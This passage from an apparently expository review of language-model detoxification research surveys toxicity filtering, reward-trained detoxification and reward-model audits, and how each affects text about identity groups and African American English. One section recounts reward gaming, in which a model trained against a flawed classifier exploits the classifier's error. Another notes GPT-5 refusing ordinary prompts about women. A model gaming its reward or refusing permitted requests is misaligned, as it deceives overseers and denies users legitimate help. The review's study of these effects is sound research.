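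The model trained on the most strictly filtered data also had much less text to learn from. Training another model on a random 22% of C4 would have shown how much of the damage came from having less text and how much from which documents were removed. The amount of text probably mattered little, because all the models trained for the same number of steps and the researchers saw no signs of overfitting.

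### Loss by gender, ethnicity and dialect

Welbl and colleagues tested text about particular groups using Wikipedia sentences from a dataset called BOLD. They used 3,204 sentences about female and male actors and 7,657 about European, African, Asian and Hispanic Americans. Wikipedia contains little abuse, so these tests mostly concern harmless text. BOLD sorts the sentences by information about the person, not by keywords, so the tests also don't depend on identity terms.

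Before filtering, the loss was nearly equal on text about actresses (3.414) and actors (3.412). After filtering, it rose for both, but more for actresses. Among the ethnic groups, it rose least on text about European Americans and most on text about Hispanic Americans, which had the lowest loss before filtering (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans).

The result for Hispanic Americans shows that detoxification can do more harm to one group's text even when the model predicted that text well beforehand. The steering experiments could not show this, because GPT-2 already predicted AAE poorly, and that alone might have explained why AAE suffered more. The unfiltered model predicted the text for Hispanic Americans better than any other group's, so filtering must have removed something that the model needed for this text in particular. The experiment does not identify which documents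 those were.

Welbl and colleagues tested dialect effects on tweets that Blodgett and colleagues' statistical model rated more than 80% likely to be AAE or mainstream English. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on the AAE tweets and 4.77 on the mainstream ones. Filtering raised the loss more on the AAE tweets.

This comparison is less controlled than the one on Wikipedia sentences, because the researchers did not restrict it to harmless tweets. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the mainstream tweets, and filtering damages the prediction of high-scoring text most. If the strictest filter raised the loss by 0.90 on tweets above 0.5 and by 0.17 on all others, as it did at the two ends of the scale on C4, the loss gap would be 0.37 for AAE and 0.28 for mainstream English. This difference would arise even if the filter treated equally scored tweets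 in the two dialects alike. Many of the high-scoring AAE tweets may be false positives, in which case the larger gap is the harm that the scorer's critics expect. People would have to judge the tweets to determine how much of the gap falls on harmless AAE.

### What human raters found

Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate what the models wrote. For each model or combination of methods, they picked 300 continuations, including disproportionately many with high toxicity scores. At least three raters judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt, and the researchers weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The methods reduced toxicity by these ratings too, and models with lower average scores mostly got lower average ratings.

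Welbl and colleagues' raters found the detoxified models' text about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as the unfiltered model's. The crowd workers who compared steered and original GPT-2 text for Xu and colleagues were much more critical. However, half of the examples they judged used AAE prompts, and Welbl and colleagues don't give separate quality ratings for dialects or groups.

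After strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be false positives. The strongest combination of methods left only three continuations in that range to rate, so the evidence for it is thin. The published examples suggest a reason for the false positives. Five of the seven from a model with filtered training data and filtered output contain a word beginning with "spic", such as the "spiciness" of a beer or the violin technique "spiccato". Those letters spell a slur for Hispanic people, which probably explains why a description of a beer scored 0.90.

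As a model produces fewer toxic texts, false positives make up a larger share of the texts a scorer flags, even if the scorer's error rates stay the same. Suppose a scorer flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of the model's texts are toxic, about 19% of the flagged texts are false positives. If detoxification lowers the toxic share to 0.2%, that figure rises to 86%, and a developer who continues to optimise the score is mainly removing harmless text.

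The same effect changes which words appear in flagged text. Of the unfiltered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of flagged continuations contained the word. The share of flagged continuations containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7% between the two models. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

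The 30.2% is the share of the strictest model's flagged texts that contain "gay", not the share of all its texts. That share is about seven times the unfiltered model's, so the strictest model produced more flagged texts with "gay" unless its total number of flagged texts fell by more than a factor of seven. The figure is good evidence that what still scores above 0.5 after detoxification depends heavily on identity terms. It does not show that the model wrote about gay people less than before, which would require counting harmless mentions in everything the model wrote.

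They also used the AAE and mainstream tweets as prompts. The human ratings in the table are the average toxicity of 100 continuations for each model and dialect.

| Model and measure | AAE prompts | Mainstream prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, probability of toxicity | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Filtered at 0.05, probability of toxicity | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Unfiltered, human rating | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered at 0.05, human rating | 0.02 | 0.04 |

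Perspective still gave higher toxicity scores after AAE prompts, while the human ratings were similar for the two dialects. Welbl and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on automatic scores alone. But the two measures are hard to compare, because Perspective's figures depend on the worst of 25 continuations and the human ratings average single ones. If the continuations were independent, Perspective's 0.22 and 0.14 would correspond to about 1.0% and 0.6% of single continuations. The human ratings of the filtered model have standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04, so they could not have detected such a small difference. The ratings are compatible with a biased scorer, but also with a real difference in toxicity between the continuations for the two dialects.

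Welbl and colleagues did not give their raters the information about dialect that changed people's judgements in the annotation experiment by Sap and colleagues. Welbl and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a language model has no identity, so it should not use reclaimed slurs even where a member of the group could. They accept that some applications call for a different rule.

### Why a small loss gap can hide suppression

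A large loss gap shows that a model has become worse at predicting a kind of text. Welbl and colleagues prove that the reverse inference fails, using a filter on finished outputs. The base model writes a text $x$ of $n$ tokens with probability $p(x)$. The filter accepts it with probability $c(x)$, and if it rejects the text, the model tries again until the filter accepts one. Even the texts that the filter likes least have some minimum chance of acceptance, $\varepsilon$. The probability that the whole system outputs $x$ is then

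$$p_f(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x} p(x)\,c(x)$$

Here $Z$ is the average acceptance rate, which cannot exceed 1. Since dividing by $Z$ can only raise the probability, and $c(x)$ is at least $\varepsilon$, it follows that $p_f(x) \ge \varepsilon\, p(x)$. Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens gives a limit on the loss gap:

$$L_f(x) - L(x) \le -\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

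For a text of 100 tokens and a minimum acceptance rate of 0.01, the limit is 4.6 divided by 100, or about 0.05 per token, so perplexity rises by less than 5%, however biased the classifier is.

Suppose a classifier flags every text about women, and the filter accepts only 1% of these texts but all other texts. If 20% of the base model's texts are about women and each of these is 100 tokens long, their share of the output falls from 20% to about 0.25%. The loss gap on these texts is only 0.044 per token, which a researcher could easily dismiss as negligible. The gap is small because the loss, like a reward for whole texts, spreads the effect of a single decision over all 100 tokens.

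Welbl and colleagues also calculated upper limits on the loss gap for picking the least toxic of four outputs. These limits were similar for all six groups in the Wikipedia data, ranging from 0.09 to 0.13. The proof shows that such figures cannot support the conclusion that this kind of selection hardly affects what a model writes about anyone.

The limit does not apply directly to a model trained on filtered data. A perfect model of the documents that remain after filtering would give the removed ones a probability of zero, so its loss on them would be infinite. Real models give them some probability because they generalise from similar documents and make errors. A loss gap of 0.17 per token makes an exact 100-token text about 24 million times less likely, but the model may write about the same subject just as often in other words. Welbl and colleagues still recommend the same caution for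 all forms of filtering, because a model that learned perfectly from the output of a biased filter would reproduce both the filter's bias and its small loss gap.

The larger gaps in loss for actresses, Hispanic Americans and AAE show that filtering made the models relatively worse at that text, but measuring how much less often the models would produce it requires counting what they write.

### What C4's word list had already removed

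Even the unfiltered model in this experiment was trained on filtered web text. C4 already excluded every page containing a word from a fixed list, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene words. This filter uses no toxicity score, but like a scorer that reacts to single words, it removes text because of individual words, regardless of context.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the word-list filter to see what it had removed. The filter had cut the dataset from 395 million to 365 million documents (about 8%) and from 198 billion to 156 billion tokens (21%). Long documents have more chances to contain a listed word, whatever their subject.

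Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen of the groups, containing 31% of the documents, were mostly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Of 22 sets of identity terms, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in removed documents. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents with the words "lesbian" and "gay" and found that 22% and 36%, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or relationships.

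They then used Blodgett and colleagues' model to assign each document its most probable dialect. The list had removed 42% of the AAE documents and 32% of the Hispanic-aligned English documents, but 6.2% of the white-aligned English documents. Of the remaining documents, 97.8% were white-aligned and 0.07% were AAE.

The dialect model was built from tweets and makes many mistakes on web pages. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three AAE speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 texts that the model had classified as AAE, with and without the word list. They recognised features of AAE in 45% of the texts that the model rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

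The 42% is therefore the removal rate for pages with vocabulary that the model associates with AAE, not for pages by AAE speakers. The removed pages probably include many song lyrics, since nearly 15% of the pages classified as AAE before the word list was applied shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. But Deas and colleagues also found signs of an effect on ordinary AAE grammar. In a separate automatic analysis, the list lowered the frequency of all 17 grammatical features that they counted. It particularly reduced the omission of "is" or "are" (as in "he running"), one of the most common features of natural AAE.

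The loss gaps in the filtering experiment by Welbl and colleagues therefore measure only additional damage. Their comparison model was trained on C4, which already lacked much of the web's text about sexual orientation and much of the little AAE on the web, so the comparison can't show any suppression caused by those earlier losses.

### Filters in later training data

Developers now choose among many more filters, but their reports often do not specify which they used. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. Some describe a toxicity classifier, others a word list, a list of blocked websites or an internal safety policy. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of a filter for harmful text in the reports on Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, among others. The report on Gemma, Google's family of open models, says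 only that heuristics and classifiers removed harmful or low-quality content. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that developers have often filtered with proprietary classifiers that outsiders cannot inspect, and that few studies have measured how the filters affect the resulting models.

Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on web pages collected in August 2024. They looked for names of people, matched them to Wikidata entries, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. They did not train language models on the filtered pages. They grouped the people by gender and as "Western" or "post-colonial". The "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table leaves out two filters that select pages by their resemblance to high-quality text.

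| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective, cut-off 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |

The filters generally removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, partly because the filters target pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed, although it was not among the five most common occupations of Western women in the data. Whether such a removal is a mistake depends on the sentence's content, and Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing some kinds of harmful text is not necessarily bad.

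Perspective hardly fits the pattern. The 0.02-point difference between Western women and Western men amounts to about four of the 22,185 mentions of Western women in the sample. This is compatible with the loss gap for actresses, because a threshold of 0.8 removes almost nothing, while Welbl and colleagues removed up to 78% of their documents. It suggests that the harm from a filter depends strongly on the threshold. A developer who uses Perspective at 0.8 will remove few harmless mentions of well-known people, but will also leave in many insults that score lower.

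The test covers groups only through individual people with Wikidata entries, so it misses sentences about "gay people" or "my Muslim neighbours", the kind that scorers are known to rate as more toxic than they are. It also removes single sentences, and would remove more mentions if it used C4's method of dropping the whole page for a single listed word.

Deas and colleagues compared the average scores that 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality gave to two sets of web pages. The dialect model had rated one set at least 80% likely to be AAE and the other, equal in size, as likely to be mainstream English. Thirteen filters, including toxicity filters, gave the mainstream pages better average scores. The comparison used no cut-offs, so it doesn't show how many documents the filters would remove. The doubts about the dialect model apply here too, because AAE speakers found AAE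 features least often in its most confident classifications.

In a second test, Deas and colleagues used texts from known sources and found that 11 of the 16 filters favored transcripts of AAE conversations over both tweets and hip hop lyrics. This suggests that the filters react more to swearwords and online spelling than to AAE grammar. But everyday AAE speech is rarely available as web text, so a filter has little of it to keep. The researchers think the choice of sources may affect the amount of AAE in training data more than filtering does. In the 12 collections they examined, AAE's share of documents ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered set of educational pages, to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered.

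Removing all filters would not give a model a good sample of AAE either. The AAE speakers judged about half of the C4 texts with AAE features unlikely to come from a native speaker, and some were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect. They considered 28.9% of the texts that had passed the word-list filter inappropriate for a language model to generate, and a higher share of the texts from before that filter was applied. The speakers agreed only slightly with each other about which texts were appropriate, so this figure depends on who does the judging.

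### Losing the ability to recognise toxicity

A model that has seen little toxic text may also be worse at telling abuse from harmless text. To test this, Welbl and colleagues trained one small toxicity classifier on the hidden activations of the unfiltered model and another on those of the model with the most strictly filtered training data. The F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.78 for the first classifier and 0.73 for the second. This modest drop matters for methods that rely on a language model to judge its own output, but F1 does not show whether the second classifier missed more abuse or flagged more harmless text.

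Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They added toxic text instead of removing it, training versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model, on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%, while the amount of clean text from C4 stayed the same. They trained each version twice.

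Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity in ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations of each attention head, a small component of the network. These classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the model trained on C4 alone, and more of them reached high accuracy.

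The improvement is useful because a developer can steer a model by shifting the activations of the attention heads that best distinguish toxic from harmless text. Adding more 4chan text to the training data made the unsteered models' output more toxic, but steered models trained on a moderate amount of it produced less toxic output than a steered model trained only on C4. This benefit reversed when the share of 4chan text became too large, and Li and colleagues advise against using as much as 25%.

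They also cite an earlier experiment by Longpre and colleagues (2023), in which filtering toxic text out of the training data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. The two experiments and the F1 result show effects in the same direction, although adding text from one forum is not the exact reverse of removing web pages that Perspective scores above 0.05. The 4chan experiment also did not test whether the additional toxic text preserved a model's ability to write harmless text about minorities or in AAE. A model trained on text from the forum could become better at recognising abuse of gay people and still learn that the word "gay" usually appears in insults.

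## Experiments that use a toxicity score as an explicit reward

Steering GPT-2 or filtering its training data can damage harmless text, but neither method trains a model to raise a score. Faal and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to do so. To try to avoid the damage that Xu and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues had reported, they built a reward model with less bias against identity terms.

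### GPT-2 trained against a corrected scorer

The reward model was BERT, Google's 110-million-parameter language model. It learned six tasks at once from the 1.8 million comments in Civil Comments. The main task was to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, and another was to name the kind of toxicity, such as an insult or a threat. The other four were to identify the genders, religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations that a comment mentions. Presumably, training a network to recognise "gay" as a sexual orientation makes it less likely to treat the word as a sign of abuse.

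For the main task, a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its annotators had marked it toxic, and as harmless only if none had. This left out about 396,000 disputed comments, or 22% of the total.

The reward was the toxicity output alone, positive for text the scorer rated non-toxic and negative for text it rated toxic. Training also used the KL penalty, and the reward for the model's most likely tokens served as the baseline for sampled continuations. The training algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), removes the incentive to raise or lower a probability by more than 10% in one update, which keeps a single bad update from ruining the model.

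Faal and colleagues started β at 0.1, then raised it by up to 1% at each adjustment if the KL divergence was above 18 and lowered it by up to 1% if the divergence was below 18. This limit is loose, since deleting every mention of a group that appears in 4% of continuations, as in the earlier example, produces a divergence of only about 0.04. At a divergence of 18, the policy could even restrict itself to a kind of continuation that the base model writes once in 66 million attempts. The penalty did keep the text readable, since a version trained without it produced strings such as "cour cour cour".

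They tested the model on 4,000 held-out prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, half toxic and half non-toxic. Each model generated 20 continuations per prompt, and Perspective scored them.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
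| DAPT | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| PPLM | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| DExperts | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

Reinforcement learning lowered measured toxicity far more than the other methods. Its lead over DExperts may be partly due to the settings, because DExperts had little effect here but Yang and colleagues found it very effective on GPT-2 Large.

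### What the identity prompts measured

Faal and colleagues also used prompts from BOLD, the collection of Wikipedia sentences on which Welbl and colleagues had measured loss. BOLD's religion prompts cover six religions and atheism.

| Subject of the prompt | Probability of toxicity, GPT-2 | Probability of toxicity, DAPT | Probability of toxicity, reinforcement learning | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, reinforcement learning |
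|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.022 | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Men | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.020 | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| European Americans | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.018 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.034 | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.020 | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Religion | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.020 | 71.2 | 95.1 |

After training, the gaps between groups almost disappeared. GPT-2's probability of toxicity was nine percentage points higher after prompts about women than after prompts about men, while the trained model's was 0.2 points higher. The figures for small groups are rough. Those for Latino Americans are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 prompts, so a probability of 0.020 would mean toxic output after two of them.

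Faal and colleagues write that a detoxified model should still cover topics related to minority groups, but they measured only toxicity and perplexity. They did not count how many continuations of the BOLD prompts, which name or describe a person, stayed on the subject or mentioned a group. A model that changed the subject after every prompt about an African American actor would score as well on toxicity as one that stayed on the subject.

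The perplexity figures don't settle the question, because they appear to describe text that the models wrote themselves, whereas the loss gap concerns harmless text that people wrote. Fluent text about something else would have a low perplexity in this test. Perplexity rose sharply only for religion, by about a third, which could be a sign of damage. However, the paper gives GPT-2 the same perplexity, 71.18, for religion and for women, so one of the two may be a copying error. It also combines all religions into one figure, which would hide any difference between Islam and Christianity.

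A few published continuations suggest that the trained model changes the subject. After a prompt about two Asian girls talking, it wrote about a film studio and the "key players in the project". After one about a man disrespecting a Black woman, it called this disturbing and moved on to a podcast. But there are only five such examples, and the original GPT-2 also went off topic.

The paper also lacks the control that would show whether correcting the scorer mattered. Faal and colleagues trained an ordinary single-task version of their scorer, but they compared it with the multi-task version only as a classifier, not as a reward. The single-task version found 71% of toxic comments, and 83% of the comments it flagged were toxic. The figures for the multi-task version were 90% and 89%. False positives therefore fell from about 14 to about 11 for every 100 toxic comments in the test.

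Those totals do not show how many of the false positives mentioned gay people or Muslims, although Civil Comments has the identity labels needed to work it out. Faal and colleagues never used the ordinary scorer as a reward, so their results do not show whether it would have made GPT-2 avoid these groups more. Their experiment shows that reinforcement learning can drive a Perspective score very low, but it provides no direct evidence for or against suppression.

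### Rewards from Perspective itself

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used one minus Perspective's toxicity score as the reward for GPT-2 Large. The method sorts the model's continuations by reward and divides them into five equal groups. It puts a marker for the group in front of each continuation and trains the model to predict the continuation from the marker and the prompt. The model then generates new continuations using the marker for the highest-reward group, and the cycle repeats. After training, every prompt gets that marker.

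The sorting uses only the order of the rewards, so even a tiny bias could put every harmless mention of a group in the worst fifth. A tiny bias could have a similar effect when a developer picks the least toxic of ten samples. Lu and colleagues' KL penalty offers slightly more protection than the usual one because they calculate the divergence in the opposite direction, from the base model to the policy. As mentions become rarer, this reversed divergence grows without limit, while the usual one levels off. But the penalty's weight was only 0.05, and removing it changed the probability of toxicity only from 0.035 to 0.031.

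On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, Quark lowered the probability of toxicity from 0.52 to 0.035, while GPT-2 Large trained with PPO reached 0.044. When Lu and colleagues asked people to compare continuations, the raters found Quark's text more topical than GPT-2's in 22% of comparisons and less topical in 14%. This is evidence against the idea that detoxified models generally change the subject. Crowd workers in the study by Xu and colleagues had found that steered models did so, but most strongly on AAE prompts, and Lu and colleagues report no separate results for dialects or identity groups.

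They also tried training only on the best group of continuations. The probability of toxicity fell further, to 0.014, but the share of distinct two-word sequences in the output dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. Optimizing more strongly for the reward thus made the model's writing much more uniform. It is unknown whether the lost variety included harmless text about minorities.

### Reward-augmented decoding

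Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, used a toxicity reward for steering. They trained a GPT-2 Small on two million comments from Civil Comments to predict each comment's toxicity label after every token. For a comment of $l$ tokens with label $\hat r$, and a prediction $r_t$ after token $t$, the training loss is

$$\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t}$$

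Later tokens get more weight because less of the comment remains to be predicted. As GPT-2 Large generates text, the method computes a reward for each likely next token and adds a multiple of that reward to the token's logit.

Troshin and colleagues show that the best prediction for a comment's opening words is a weighted average of the labels of all comments that begin that way. A scorer trained like this can therefore penalise an identity term when it is only a candidate for the next word, before any abuse follows. In Civil Comments, the share of toxic comments is 20 percentage points higher among those about gay and lesbian people than overall. If the scorer's predictions for "gay" and another word differed by that much, their rewards would differ by 0.2, and steering at a strength of 10 would make "gay" about seven times less likely relative to the other word.

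The low-rank version by Troshin and colleagues is faster because it predicts a score for the text so far and an adjustment for each possible next token in a single pass, whereas Deng and Raffel's scorer has to process every candidate token separately. In training, Troshin and colleagues also pulled the adjustments for randomly chosen tokens towards zero. That could keep rare identity terms or AAE spellings at roughly their original probability, but they did not test this. They trained their most fluent version to match the scores from Deng and Raffel's scorer, so it probably learned that scorer's errors too.

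Both teams measured toxicity, fluency and variety. Troshin and colleagues also used MAUVE, which compares the distributions of steered and unsteered text but would barely change if a small group disappeared from the steered text. They acknowledge that lowering toxicity may introduce other harms.

| Study | Use of the score | Source of the reward | Judge of toxicity | Identity or dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
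| Faal and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Multi-task scorer trained on Civil Comments | Perspective | Identities in prompts, no count of mentions |
| Lu and colleagues | Repeated training on sorted continuations | Perspective | Perspective and people | Not reported |
| Deng and Raffel | Steering | Scorer trained on Civil Comments | Perspective | Not reported |
| Troshin and colleagues | Steering | Scorer trained on Civil Comments, or a copy of Deng and Raffel's | Perspective and an open classifier | Not reported |

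### When the reward and the evaluation share errors

Quark used Perspective scores both as the reward and to evaluate the result. The other three studies used separate scorers for training, but Jigsaw was responsible for both the Civil Comments labels and Perspective, so the two kinds of scorer probably overrate the toxicity of some of the same harmless text.

Suppose that 2% of a model's continuations are insults, 4% are harmless mentions of a group, and the rest are harmless text about other things. The training scorer and the evaluation scorer both flag every insult and mention. One detoxified model replaces the insults with harmless text about other things and keeps the mentions, while another replaces the mentions and keeps the insults.

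| Model | Probability of toxicity, scorer with the same errors | Probability of toxicity, scorer without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79% | 40% |
| Insults replaced | 64% | 0% |
| Mentions replaced | 40% | 40% |

These figures use 25 independent continuations per prompt. An evaluation scorer that shares the reward scorer's errors gives a better score to the model that still writes every insult. A scorer with independent errors would reveal that mistake, but even a perfect scorer would not penalise a model that had dropped both the insults and the mentions.

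Human ratings of toxicity provide a partial check on Perspective's scores. Raters in the Quark study preferred Quark to the original GPT-2, so the improvement was not just an artefact of Perspective. They judged Quark's text less toxic than DAPT's in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%, although the probability of toxicity measured with Perspective was 0.035 for Quark and 0.36 for DAPT. The two results are not directly comparable, because the raters judged single continuations, but the ratings do not confirm the tenfold difference measured with Perspective.

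Troshin and colleagues found the same relative results with an open toxicity classifier as with Perspective. This agreement makes it less likely that their method exploits a quirk of one scorer, but it does not rule out errors that many scorers share, such as overrating the toxicity of the word "gay".

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No known detoxification study from 2025 or 2026 trains a model against a toxicity score and reports how often the model mentions identity groups, or writes in African American English (AAE), before and after training, though several come close.

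Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 8B on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, using one reinforcement learning method and two methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The reward came from a general preference model, not a toxicity scorer. Before and after training, they used tweets in both dialects to compare how strongly the model associated personality traits with speakers of AAE and of mainstream English. The pattern of associations hardly changed. These associations could persist even if the model lost the ability to write AAE.

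In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) counted topics in 450,000 completions of openings such as "Women can" and "Men can" from 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Without a system prompt, GPT-5 named breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 completions about men and in none of 10,000 about women. Toxicity classifiers rated the breast cancer texts as harmless. Counting topics therefore revealed a gap that toxicity scores missed, but the models differ in size, training data and much else, so the study cannot show that a reward caused it. GPT-5 also refused 11.5% of the openings about women and 0.6% of those about men, which accounts for some of the missing text.

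*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) compares the toxicity, variety and perplexity of text from GPT-2 Large models trained with PPO, Quark and DPO, which learns from pairs of texts without a separate reward model. DPO had the lowest probability of toxicity, 0.026, and the least varied text. The toxicity figures are doubtful because those for the older methods match the ones that Lu and colleagues published in 2022, while the figure for the original GPT-2 is only half of theirs. As a result, DAPT, one of the older methods, appears to make GPT-2 more toxic. Scores from different versions of Perspective would explain the mismatch.

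*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) fine-tunes models on detoxified text, without a reward. It finds fewer toxic words in their output afterward, but also shorter responses, some of them empty. An empty response contains no toxicity and no identity terms, so a count of harmless identity mentions has to take response length into account.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) argues that reward models that penalise AAE reinforce "linguistic erasure". Its evidence is an audit of reward models, so the effect on the writing of a model trained with them is an inference.

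### The missing experiment

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) deliberately introduced an error into a reward to see how it affected reinforcement learning. The model completed Sudoku grids, and its reward came from a classifier trained on one million examples. These included 500 invalid grids, all ending in 7, that the researchers had labeled as valid. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted all of another 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the correct solutions, and fewer than 15% of the model's grids were valid.

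This shows that a rare labeling error can dominate a trained model's output. In Sudoku, though, the error earned too high a reward, whereas a toxicity scorer gives harmless mentions of identity terms too low a reward. Training spreads an overrewarded pattern until anyone reading the output can see it, but an underrewarded pattern can only become rarer, and readers may not notice that it is gone.

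To settle the question for toxicity, researchers could train the same base model with the same algorithm and prompts against two scorers that differ only in how they treat identity terms. The corrected classifier and the control version that Dixon and colleagues trained would be a better example to follow than the two scorers of Faal and colleagues, because the multi-task scorer in that pair was also much better at finding toxic comments. Before training, researchers could use measures such as those of Borkan and colleagues to confirm that the scorers differ in bias but hardly in accuracy.

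People who don't know which model wrote each text would then read continuations of neutral prompts and count the harmless mentions of each group. The researchers should compare models that people judge equally toxic, since stronger detoxification may remove more content of every kind. If mentions fell equally under both scorers, the training itself would be the likely cause. If they fell further under the ordinary scorer, the difference would measure the effect of its bias.

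The experiment does not need to be large. If 4% of one model's continuations mention a group and 2% of the other's do, about 1,100 continuations from each model, one per prompt, give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 4% to 3% with the same probability would take about 5,300 from each. Faal and colleagues generated 80,000 per model. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

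Researchers could also test the formula for the trained policy by planting an error in the reward. They could lower the reward by 0.3 for any text that contains an ordinary word such as "violin", and choose prompts for which 4% of the base model's continuations contain that word. With β fixed at 0.1, the formula predicts that training will reduce this share to about 0.2%. The difference between the predicted and observed shares would show how far real training departs from the theory.

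The experiment needs separate AAE prompts, because a model seldom writes AAE unprompted, and AAE speakers should judge the continuations. A test from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) could supplement their judgements. It measures the perplexity of an AAE continuation and a mainstream one after a context in each dialect. If training against a biased scorer makes a model switch from AAE to mainstream English, the AAE continuation should become less likely relative to the mainstream one after an AAE context, and this change should be smaller with the corrected scorer.

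## Audits of present-day reward models

Developers of current assistants usually don't rely on a toxicity score alone. They train a reward model on people's choices between two replies to the same prompt, then train the assistant to earn a high reward from it. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that these choices often mix several aims, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The harmlessness data could bring back the errors of toxicity scorers, because annotators reject many replies that insult a group, and those replies usually name the group.

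Reward models typically learn from such choices through the Bradley–Terry model. With $r(x,y)$ for the reward of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, it sets the probability that people prefer one reply to another at

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big)}$$

Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Suppose that in 400 pairs exactly one of the two replies contains the word "Muslims", and that annotators rejected that reply in 300 of them because it was insulting. A reward model that could detect only the word would fit these choices best by scoring replies with the word lower by log 3, or about 1.1 points. A real reward model can also detect the insults, but it may still learn to penalise the word if the data contain few harmless replies about Muslims, as Dixon and colleagues found with a toxicity scorer.

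The reward models behind the best-known commercial assistants are not public, so researchers audit open ones, mostly chosen from RewardBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher reward. In the main audits of identity terms and dialect, researchers only score texts and don't train an assistant on the rewards. These audits can therefore show which replies a reward model scores higher, but not how training on those rewards would change an assistant's writing.

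### Group names as one-word answers

Christian and colleagues tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench in January 2025. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens in models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 in those built on Meta's Llama 3. Because the models scored every token, the researchers did not have to guess in advance which words a model might penalise.

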